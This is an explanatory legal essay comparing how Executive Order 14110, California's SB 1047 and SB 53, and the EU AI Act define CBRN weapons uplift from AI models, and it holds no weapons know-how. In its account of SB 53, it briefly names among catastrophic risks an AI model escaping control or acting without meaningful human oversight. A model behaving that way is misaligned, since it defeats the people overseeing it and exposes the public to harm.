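# Whose capability counts: ordinary persons, non-experts and expert-level assistance in AI weapons law

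## What the four legal texts say and where each puts a person

Large AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can explain laboratory methods, find out why an experiment failed and summarise a scientific field. Some of this would help a person who wants to make a weapon, but so would almost any source of knowledge. A chemistry textbook helps a little, and few people want to regulate textbooks for that reason. Lawmakers who write rules for AI models therefore need wording that separates the help they care about from help that was already available.

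Four texts supply most of the wording now in use. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, refers to "non-experts". California's Senate Bill (SB) 1047, from August 2024, refers to an "ordinary person". The EU AI Act, from 2024, mentions lowered "barriers to entry". California's SB 53, from September 2025, refers to "expert-level assistance". Only the AI Act and SB 53 are in force.

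All four texts concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons spread a disease or a toxin, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atoms. These are the everyday meanings; the three American texts list the four kinds without defining them.

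In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. SB 53 defines it as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps), including those used in any later retraining by the developer. The other texts use different terms for roughly the same group: "covered model" in SB 1047, "dual-use foundation model" in the executive order, and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the AI Act.

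### Uplift and baseline

Suppose a history graduate, a biology undergraduate and a practising virologist each ask an AI model why the cells in their dish died overnight. All three get the same page of likely causes (contamination, the wrong acidity, an incubator that drifted off temperature) with a way to check each one. The history graduate has to look up many of the words and has never held a pipette. The undergraduate knows the words but has never had to diagnose a dead culture, so the page may save a week. The virologist had already thought of most of what the page lists.

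Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI model compared with what that person could do without it. Write C(p, B) for the chance that person p solves the problem using a set of sources B, which might be the internet, a shelf of textbooks or an older AI model. B is the baseline. If M is the new model, then

U(p) = C(p, B + M) − C(p, B).

With some invented numbers:

| Person | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift |
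|---|---|---|---|
| History graduate | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Biology undergraduate | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Virologist | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

The undergraduate, the person in the middle, gains the most here in absolute terms, but the history graduate has the largest relative gain, a fivefold rise compared with the undergraduate's threefold one. None of the four texts specifies which comparison to use.

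Uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the person. If the undergraduate already had a good troubleshooting forum that raised the chance of success without the model to 50%, and the same model still brought it to 60%, the uplift would fall from 40 points to 10. A claim that a model provides uplift is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the person and the baseline.

There is also the quality of the page itself, Q(M). Another virologist could read the page and judge whether a competent colleague would have written it. That judgement doesn't depend on who asked the question, so Q(M) is the same for all three askers.

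A legal text can base its test on any of these quantities. If it measures the model's help using the ability or access of a real or imagined person, that person is its reference actor.

### The texts and the duties that hang on them

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), was mainly a reporting measure. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report to the government on their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities). President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

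The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went much further. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". These harms included the creation or use of a CBRN weapon resulting in mass casualties. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

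SB 53 followed a year later. The enacted text, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not ban release. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The requirements took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer.

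The European wording is in a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law that guide interpretation but impose no duties. The passage, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 110*, lists CBRN risks among the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate those risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, offers one detailed way to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the Code's release to 10 July 2025 and calls it voluntary. Providers may show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to the same overview, the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement by the Commission starts on 2 August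 2026, with an extra year for models already on the market when the rules took effect.

| Text | Operative words | Date and status | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Biden signed it on 30 October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Developers report training plans, security measures and red-team results to the federal government |
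| SB 1047 | Leaves out information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | The legislature passed it in August 2024; Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Developers assess the model before release and withhold it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" | In force since 1 August 2024; rules for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 | Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk assess and mitigate that risk |
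| EU Code of Practice | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | The Commission published it on 10 July 2025; voluntary | Signatories adopt a safety framework and complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market |
| SB 53 | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a framework and summarise their risk assessments; all frontier developers report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |

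Whether any of these phrases matters for a particular model depends first on the model's size. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its framework duty applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A model's ability to give advice on weapons or biology doesn't affect whether the statute covers it, but for covered models, "expert-level assistance" helps determine which risks the developer has to look for. SB 1047 would have required both the same amount of computing and a training cost above $100 million, with a separate test for large models built by retraining covered ones. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Code's chairs drafted their chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the resulting obligations,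 but they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

The executive order differs from the other three texts because its weapons phrase is part of the definition of a dual-use foundation model, so what a model could do helped decide whether it was covered. In practice, coverage here too depended largely on size. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

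The European row of the table is still current after the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the main rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but those rules form a separate part of the Act. The wording of Articles 51 to 55, on models with systemic risk, and of recital 110 is unchanged. The one relevant change is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by an implementing act. It must now assess whether a code covers the obligations in the Act and publish the result. Providers can rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate, but according to the amending regulation's recitals, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Signing the Code therefore remains a recognised route to compliance but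 does not prove it.

### Three places for the yardstick

SB 1047 uses the ordinary person as a baseline person, meaning a reference actor whose access to other sources determines which help does not count. This person appears only in an exclusion, under which harm from information in a model's output is not a critical harm if an ordinary person could reasonably have got that information from public sources other than a covered model. The ordinary person never uses the regulated model or tries to make anything. In the notation above, this person helps to fix B. Developers, and eventually courts, would have had to argue over how diligent or well-read an ordinary person is.

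In the executive order, the non-expert is the assisted person, whose ability the model must raise for the text to apply. This person is the p in U(p), and the drafters were concerned with how much easier the model makes it for such people to design, synthesise, acquire or use a weapon. A model that only made experienced virologists faster would not fit the phrase, but the order introduces the phrase as an example ("such as by"), which leaves room for other serious risks. The order's reporting section also names a different group, "non-state actors", in connection with biological weapons. This group is defined by affiliation, so it may well include people with doctorates in virology.

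SB 53 sets a standard of help, Q(M), which measures how good the model's assistance is. "Expert-level" describes that assistance, and the statute names no recipient. It does not define what level counts as expert, or in which field. SB 53 has its own public-information exclusion, which covers information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This gives it a baseline too, but that baseline does not refer to an ordinary person.

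Recital 110 says that barriers to entry can come down but does not specify for whom. The Code of Practice refers to "malicious actors", a term that defines people by their intent, so it covers a malicious history graduate as well as a malicious virologist. The Code comes closest to the executive order's approach because it includes a person who receives assistance, but it does not specify that person's level of skill.

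The four phrases are about different things, so they do not form a single scale from ordinary person to non-expert to expert, and SB 53 does not simply set a higher bar than the others. SB 1047's phrase is about what was available without the model, the order's is about how far the model raises the ability of people who lack expertise, and SB 53's is about how good the help is. The EU recital's is about whether entry has become easier for an unspecified person.

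The answers can differ. If the page about dead cells had been about something dangerous and had taken the undergraduate from 20% to 60%, it would be strong evidence under the order's phrase, assuming an undergraduate counts as a non-expert, even if a virologist thought the page mediocre. A brilliant page that only virologists could follow might be expert-level assistance under SB 53 but barely help non-experts. SB 1047 would not have counted the resulting harm if an ordinary person could reasonably have found everything on either page in public sources, however much the page helped its reader. A model that gives expert-level advice to people with no training could satisfy both the "non-expert" and "expert-level" phrases.

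A developer would also need different evidence for each. For SB 1047's exclusion, the natural evidence is a search of public sources. For the order's phrase, it is an experiment in which people without expertise attempt a task with and without the model. For SB 53's phrase, specialists could grade the model's answers, with no need to recruit novices.

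## SB 1047: deciding what an ordinary person could already find

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so no court had to decide who its "ordinary person" was. Anyone who reuses the phrase will have to decide this, which is harder than it seems.

Section 22602(g) of SB 1047, as passed by the California Legislature, defines critical harm in two parts. The first part lists harms that a covered model, or a derivative of one, caused or materially enabled. The second part excludes some of those harms, and one of the exclusions uses the phrase "ordinary person." A court would first consider what the model did for the actual attacker, and would consider the ordinary person only if the model had done enough to satisfy the first part.

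Large penalties would have depended on what an ordinary person could already find. If a violation of the bill led to death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model above the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been more than $10 million, before any damages. But a critical harm would not automatically have been a violation, because the developer's main duties were to take reasonable care and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

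### What the model did for the attacker

The bill does not define "materially enabled". According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a walkthrough from the sponsors' side, judges would often look for a "but-for cause", meaning something without which the harm would not have happened. The summary is explaining a neighbouring exclusion, which covers harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The key words are the same, so the test probably applies to both.

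Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, gives a similar account in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin says ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) would not treat a developer as having enabled the harm if access to its model didn't help the attacker, who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

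In the notation for uplift, the court compares C(a, B + M) with C(a, B), where a is the actual attacker and B is what that attacker had. "Materially" presumably rules out trivial gains, but the bill sets no numerical threshold. A model that saved two weeks on a two-year project might well fail the but-for test, while one that got the attacker past a step where every earlier attempt had failed would probably pass.

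At this stage an attacker's expertise helps the developer, because the more the attacker could have done without the model, the weaker the case that the model made the difference.

### Who the ordinary person is

The exclusion applies to harm from information that a covered model outputs, if that information is "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. It does not depend on what the attacker knew or could have found.

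SB 1047 used a capable adversary as its standard for security and an ordinary person as its standard for what the public could already find. Section 22603(a)(1) would have required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defines an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. The two standards are compatible, because a developer can plan for a well-funded intruder and still be answerable for information that only specialists could have found.

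Choosing a less able person as the baseline makes SB 1047 cover more harms. The exclusion applies to information only if the baseline person, here an ordinary person, could reasonably get it from public sources other than covered models. A specialist could get all of that information and a good deal more, so an ordinary-person baseline excludes fewer harms than a specialist baseline would.

Suppose a bookkeeper with no scientific training uses a covered model to make a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. The model turned a set of specialist papers into instructions that the bookkeeper could follow. The bookkeeper could not have made the weapon without it, so the model materially enabled the harm. An ordinary person could not have got those instructions from public sources (assume for now that no smaller AI model would have supplied them), so the exclusion does not apply and this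 is a critical harm. If the model had only repeated an encyclopedia article, the exclusion would have applied, even if the bookkeeper would never have thought to look in an encyclopedia and could not have made the weapon without the model.

The attacker might instead be a virologist who has been stuck on one step for two years until the model finds the answer in three obscure papers. The virologist could have read all three and might have come across them eventually, but being stuck for two years is decent evidence that the model materially enabled what followed. The exclusion does not apply because an ordinary person could not reasonably have found the answer, so the harm counts even though the virologist had access to the papers. If the bill had used a specialist as its baseline, the harm would have been excluded.

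The developer could still win the case involving the virologist, but only on the first question. If the virologist already had the three papers and was a few days from the answer, the model probably enabled nothing material. An attacker's expertise can therefore defeat a claim about causation without triggering the exclusion.

The exclusion also covers only information. If a model placed orders or ran laboratory equipment itself, its actions would be at least partly responsible for the resulting harm, and the developer could not invoke the exclusion just by pointing to a textbook that describes the same steps.

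### How the wording changed during 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a different test in the 20 March version. That test was whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that it could help someone cause one of the listed harms and that doing so without a covered model would be "significantly more difficult".

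That is close to a test of uplift, but it does not specify who must find the task significantly more difficult without the model. A weapon that a bookkeeper could never make without the model might be only slightly harder for a virologist to make without it. The definition did mention experts elsewhere, as testers, since it counted a capability even if the capability would show up only after outside experts had modified the model.

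The version that the California Legislature printed on 5 June kept the test but changed the comparison. The test was now whether the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". Models qualified for that exemption if their developers could give reasonable assurance that the models had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The comparison could therefore assume access to exempt covered models.

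An amendment removed the test two weeks later. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, explains why. The committee thought the old wording excluded too many harms. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors had meant to exclude only information that a model could provide but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore proposed to exclude only harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". It approved the bill by 8 votes to 0, and LegiScan records the amendment on 20 June.

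The robot example is a good objection to applying the old test to a model's actions, but a weaker one to applying it to weapons advice, where it makes sense to ask how much harder the task would be without the model. The committee could have kept the comparison for information and dropped it for conduct. Instead, the new exclusion depended on where else the information could be found, and difficulty no longer mattered. Read literally, "otherwise publicly accessible" would have excluded harm from a fact published only in a single obscure journal, however unlikely anyone was to find it there.

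The committee admitted that its wording was imperfect, though for other reasons. It thought the wording would in effect give advanced AI the protections that the internet has under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The wording also did not account for online information that had itself come from another advanced AI. Wiener agreed to keep working on the language.

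The amendments of 15 August added the ordinary-person standard. Under it, Calvin explains, information falls within the exclusion only if it is accessible by an ordinary person, "not only by people with highly specialized skills". Calvin gives the example of a bioweapon attack that depends on an expert-quality synthesis of obscure virology papers, which would count as a critical harm. The change widened the bill by moving specialist literature out of the exclusion, though Calvin presents it as a clarification. Much of the August package narrowed the bill, for instance by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

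The text that the Assembly passed on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August differed from the June wording in two other ways. "Enabled" had become "materially enabled", which restored some of the comparison that the committee had removed, now as part of causation. Covered models also no longer counted as sources under the exclusion. That partly addresses the committee's concern about information from other AI systems, but if a covered model writes a web page that an ordinary person can find, it is unclear whether the source is the page or the model.

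### Known, accessible or easily googled

People who debated the final text online read the clause in opposite ways. On one reading, it protects a developer only if an ordinary person would know the information. The ordinary person of tort law knows that ice makes roads slippery, but perhaps not much about computers, let alone virology, so the exclusion would cover almost nothing. On the other reading, it protects the developer if an ordinary person could get the information. Ordinary people can get nearly everything with the help of chatbots too small to be covered models, so a developer would have to worry mainly about models that work out something new.

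The wording rules out limiting the exclusion to information an ordinary person already knows. "Accessible" describes something a person can get, and "from sources" would make little sense if the person had to know it already. A developer wouldn't lose the exclusion just because most people have never looked up how a particular toxin works.

A paper that anyone can download but few can understand is a harder case. The better reading is that an ordinary person must be able to find the information and make sense of it with reasonable effort, though the text doesn't specify how much effort is reasonable. A developer could argue that the paper is accessible in the ordinary sense, as a library book in Latin is accessible to someone who can't read Latin. But the clause refers to "the information", and a person who can't follow the paper has only the document. The phrase "by an ordinary person" must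 also add something to "publicly". If a download were enough, the phrase would add very little, and the clause would give the wrong result in Calvin's example of the virology papers.

The bill defines "person" to include companies, associations and groups acting in concert, as well as individuals. Read literally, this definition means an "ordinary person" could be an ordinary company, which might reasonably hire a consultant to explain the papers. A court would probably reject this reading because it would let specialist skill back into the test, but a drafter could avoid the argument by writing "individual".

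The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the clause more simply, as leaving out "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". This correctly includes information people could find but don't already know, since people google things they don't know. But the description is narrower than the clause's wording. A book in a public library may be reasonably accessible without being easy to find through a search engine, so a developer could sometimes rely on the clause where the summary suggests otherwise. The summary also describes the bill as including only "marginal risks", which is imprecise because the exclusion can remove a harm that would never have happened without the model, as with the bookkeeper and the encyclopedia.

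For smaller chatbots, the bill's text supports the second reading. The exclusion rules out only covered models and their derivatives as sources. A model trained from scratch below the bill's thresholds is neither, so its answers count as information an ordinary person could already get. If such a model can explain the obscure virology papers to a layperson, the explanation is arguably accessible, and Calvin's example is no longer a critical harm. The exclusion would have expanded as models below the thresholds improved, even if the bill was never amended. It would still have had limits, because a small model may refuse to answer or get the hard parts wrong, and an ordinary person would have trouble spotting the errors.

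The exclusion keeps rival covered models out of the baseline. If ten developers had each released a covered model that gave the same dangerous answer, none could have relied on the other nine under the exclusion. Each might still have argued, on the first question, that the attacker would have used another model, because a strict but-for test includes rival models in the baseline.

### What SB 53 changed

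SB 53's exclusion drops the ordinary-person test and applies when the same information is public, in a "substantially similar form", somewhere other than in a foundation model's output. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents. SB 53 excludes foreseeable and material risks, whereas SB 1047 excluded harms, so a developer has to apply SB 53's exclusion when assessing a model, before any real attack.

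Without SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person, specialist literature can count as public, which makes the exclusion wider and the law narrower. The words "substantially similar form" narrow the exclusion, because a developer can't defend a clear set of instructions by pointing to fragments of it in a dozen places. SB 1047 didn't include those words, so a developer could at least have argued that the information was accessible because each fragment was.

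The last difference is which AI models count as sources for the baseline. SB 53 excludes all foundation models, including the small ones that SB 1047 allowed. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition has no computing threshold, so it covers small chatbots as well as the largest models.

Some examples show how the two exclusions can give different results. The examples assume that the model's help is otherwise serious enough to count, which under SB 53 requires it to be expert-level assistance.

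| What the model outputs | SB 1047's exclusion | SB 53's exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from a popular encyclopedia, in much the same words | Applies | Applies |
| A passage from a free but obscure virology paper, almost word for word | Fails if an ordinary person could not reasonably find or follow it | Applies, since the paper is public and the form is similar |
| Plain instructions that combine ten such papers | Fails, unless a model below the threshold would give an ordinary person the same | Fails, unless someone has published a similar synthesis |
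| An answer that small chatbots already give but no website does | Probably applies | Fails, since the only other sources are foundation models |

SB 53's exclusion is better for developers whose models recite specialist papers, while SB 1047's would have been better for those whose models repeat what smaller models already explain. SB 53's baseline is also steadier, because better small models don't enlarge it directly. They could still enlarge it indirectly, because once someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, a developer can argue that the website is now the source. SB 53's wording doesn't clearly rule out that argument.

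## Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act: deciding whether a barrier to entry has been lowered

California's two exclusions depend on what people could have found without the model. Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act focus on what the model makes easier, which both describe as lowering a barrier to entry. In economics, the term means anything that keeps new firms out of a market. For would-be weapon makers, barriers include a lack of scientific knowledge, laboratory skill or willing suppliers. The order refers to lowering the barrier for "non-experts", while Recital 110 of the Act does not specify whose barrier is lowered.

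### When a barrier comes down

The metaphor can mean two things, and they can give different answers for the same model.

A barrier might be a line between people who can do something and people who can't. Someone has to choose the minimum chance of success, t, that counts as being able to do it. With sources B, the line sits at the least trained person p for whom C(p, B) ≥ t. A model lowers the barrier if someone with less training reaches t with its help. Suppose the invented numbers for the history graduate, the undergraduate and the virologist described a step towards a weapon instead of a dish of dead cells.

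| Chance that counts as getting in (t) | Who gets in without the model | Who gets in with it | Has the barrier come down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All three | All three | No |
| 5% | Undergraduate and virologist | All three | Yes, to the history graduate |
| 50% | Virologist | Undergraduate and virologist | Yes, to the undergraduate |
| 80% | Virologist | Virologist | No |

The model is the same in every row. A threshold of 80% excludes the undergraduate's rise from 20% to 60%, and a threshold of 1% excludes every rise because all three people started above 1%.

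Alternatively, the barrier might be the difficulty each person faces. Lowering it then means making the task easier for that person, though they may still fail. This is the same as uplift, U(p). The history graduate's rise from 2% to 10% therefore counts as lowering the barrier.

Measuring how far the barrier drops fits both texts better than asking who gets over it. A barrier can be lowered without being removed, and "substantially" in the order describes the size of the drop. A developer therefore couldn't fall outside the order's wording just by showing that most novices still fail with the model. But neither text gives a figure for how large a drop is enough, or specifies whether to measure it in percentage points or as a ratio.

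### The order's clause, word by word

Section 3(k) of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mentions non-experts in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples of how such a risk could arise. The one about weapons is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use them.

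Executive Order 14110 joins the verbs "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" with "or", so help with any one of them is enough. A model that made it far easier to design a weapon would fit the clause even if the designer could never build it. A developer might object that someone who has only produced a drawing hasn't overcome a barrier to entry. That is a fair point about the danger, but it is weak as a reading of the clause, which lists "design" separately.

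A model can raise a novice's chance of completing one step far more than it raises the chance of producing a weapon. Say a novice has a 20% chance of getting the design right, a 10% chance of managing the laboratory work and a 50% chance of obtaining the materials. If the three are independent, the chance of succeeding at all of them is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%. A model that raises the chance of a good design to 80% raises the overall chance to 4%. The gain is 60 percentage points for the design and 3 for the finished weapon, and the clause's wording allows an assessor to use the larger figure.

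The word "acquire" also widens the clause, because people can buy or steal a weapon without knowing any science. The expertise they lack in that case is more like a smuggler's than a chemist's.

The order doesn't define "non-expert", and the term's meaning depends on which field the expertise must be in. If any scientific training makes a person an expert, a bookkeeper is a non-expert but a nuclear physicist is an expert, even when the weapon is a virus. If experts must know the field that the weapon draws on, the physicist is a non-expert too. If they must have made such a weapon before, almost everyone is a non-expert, including most virologists. A stricter definition of "expert" therefore makes the clause cover help given to more people.

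Section 4.4 directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult "experts in AI and CBRN issues", which is slight evidence that "expert" means someone with knowledge of a field. That is also the most workable meaning, since almost everyone would be a non-expert if the term required experience making weapons.

Whether a model lowers the barrier for non-experts matters less because the executive order's definition introduces that test with "such as by." A model that helped only virologists, but let them make a far deadlier weapon, would still fall under the definition's general words because it would perform well at a task that poses a serious risk to public health. A developer could reply that the drafters chose to mention non-experts and would have mentioned experts if they had meant to include them, but this reply is weak because the drafters put the general words first and offered the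 rest as examples.

The next example in the definition, on cyberattacks, supports the broad reading. It covers "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, without specifying who would use the model. A model that helped only elite hackers would satisfy it, so it would be odd if the same definition deliberately excluded a model that helped only elite virologists.

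The definition also covers models with technical safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. A chatbot that refuses every question about toxins can still be a dual-use foundation model. An assessor therefore has to consider what the model could help a non-expert do without the safeguards, even if a non-expert couldn't get past them.

Other sections of the order address the same danger without referring to non-experts. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on red-teaming, section 4.2 required companies to report any results they had on lowering the barrier to biological weapons for "non-state actors". It omits the word "substantially", so small effects counted, but a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Non-state actors are also a different group from non-experts, since they can include trained virologists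 but not an untrained conscript in a foreign army. Section 4.1(b), which mentions neither group, directed the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether models can generate outputs that may represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats. This is closer to SB 53's standard of help than to anything in section 3(k).

### How agencies read "non-experts" before the revocation

Officials had about fifteen months to use the phrase before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The agencies discussed here either repeated it or described the attacker in other terms, but none said who counted as a non-expert.

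The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The Bureau copied the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model into the draft but did not explain "non-experts", although it defined "company" and noted that the word may cover universities. When the Bureau quoted the order's definition in the rule's introduction, it stopped just before "such as by" and so left out the mention of non-experts.

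The Bureau had a practical reason not to dwell on the term "non-expert". Companies would have had to notify it every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned within six months. A company knows in advance how much computing power a run will use, but nobody can measure how much a model helps non-experts before the model exists. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and computing clusters. After receiving a notification, it would have sent the company questions, including about red-team results, to answer within 30 days. The Bureau had already collected similar information through a mandatory survey issued in January 2024, so reporting under the order began without a settled meaning for "non-expert".

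The Bureau of Industry and Security said the government needed safety information because "foreign adversaries or non-state actors" might use the models to develop weapons. The same words appear in both the Federal Register notice and the Bureau's announcement of the rule. A foreign adversary can employ its own virologists, so the Bureau evidently did not think the order's concern was limited to amateurs. The order's phrase "such as by" left room for that reading.

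A second Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), came closer to analysing the phrase. The order had asked for a report on models whose weights anyone can download. That report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), treats non-experts using these models to make CBRN weapons as one of two main risks to public safety. But when the agency explained why open weights might increase that risk, it referred to "a wider range of actors", including people who couldn't otherwise develop an advanced model or get round a closed model's safeguards.

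On this account, non-experts are people who lack skill with AI, which includes a virologist who can't write code but not a programmer who failed biology. Open weights might help the virologist by removing the need to defeat a company's safeguards, even if the model adds little to what the virologist knows about viruses. That is a real effect of releasing weights, but it is hard to describe as lowering a barrier for non-experts unless the meaning of "expert" shifts from skill in biology to skill with AI partway through the argument.

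NTIA acknowledged part of this problem. It said it was unclear how an actor's technical expertise would change the comparison between open and closed models, and it recommended analysing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately. It also noted that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the highest barrier, since producing the pathogen, toxin or chemical still takes equipment and practical expertise. This gives drafters a reason to specify which barrier the law is about.

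The report is more definite about the baseline. NTIA counted only "marginal" risks, meaning those that open weights add. A risk had to exceed the risk from closed models, the risk from search engines, other technologies and smaller AI models, and the risk from open models already in circulation. The agency designed these comparisons to decide whether to restrict open weights, so they don't all suit the definition in section 3(k), which also covers closed models. The comparison with search engines does suit it, because "lowering" a barrier requires a starting point and the internet is the obvious one.

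Using that baseline, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on these weapons tasks. If so, no unmodified model of the time fitted the order's weapons example, though a modified one might have, or a model might have fitted one of the order's other examples. The finding does not cover models released since.

NTIA also treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the definition, and called this a limitation because better methods let small models match larger ones. A drafter who wants to protect against help for non-experts should take this limitation seriously, because a small model that matches a larger one gives a non-expert the same help.

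Section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI could be misused for CBRN threats. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, department official Mary Ellen Callahan predicted that AI would lower barriers "for all actors, including malign actors". According to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), the department's report also referred to "malign actors' enhanced ability" to plan and carry out CBRN attacks. Both descriptions define the attacker by intent, as the EU's Code of Practice later did.

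### How the actor dropped out of recital 110

Recital 110 attributes its list of dangers to "international approaches". One of these is clearly the G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, published on 30 October 2023 (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023), the same day President Biden signed the order. Under this voluntary code, developers should consider whether their systems could "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", at any stage from developing or designing a weapon to acquiring or using one.

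The Hiroshima Process text is missing a comma and reads "design acquisition". The recital, as Holistic AI reproduces it, is missing the same comma. Both lists also end with an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The EU's drafters almost certainly worked from the G7 text or from a shared source.

In the G7 sentence, AI systems lower the barriers to entry, while the AI Act's recital refers to barriers that "can be lowered" without naming AI systems as the cause. The recital also omits the G7's reference to non-state actors. The word "including", which introduced those actors in the G7 sentence, now introduces weapons, so the recital refers to barriers to entry "including for weapons development". Read literally, this makes weapons only one example of what the barriers restrict, so the recital could also cover easier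 access to dangerous materials by people who are not seeking a weapon.

The recital omits the G7 text's reference to non-state actors, but this mainly changes the emphasis. The G7 text used "including" to introduce non-state actors as an example, so it already covered help to a government laboratory. Providers cannot tell from the recital whether to worry first about ordinary people, terrorist groups or armies.

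Seven months after the G7 code, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU chose narrower wording. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognises severe risks from a model's potential capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors in advancing" chemical or biological weapons. Unlike the G7 code, it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and covers the means of delivering a weapon.

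The Seoul wording also doesn't mention a barrier, which matters for skilled attackers. If someone is already halfway to a weapon, helping them progress faster would be hard to describe as lowering a barrier to entry, but it is plainly assistance in "advancing" the work. The wording covers a virologist in a terrorist group without any argument about expertise, but it doesn't cover one in a state weapons programme, however much the model helps.

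The binding duty on providers under the AI Act is in Article 55, which covers "systemic risk" as defined in Article 3(65). Recital 110 only guides interpretation, the Seoul statement is a political declaration, and the G7 code is voluntary, so none of them sets a provider's obligations under the Act.

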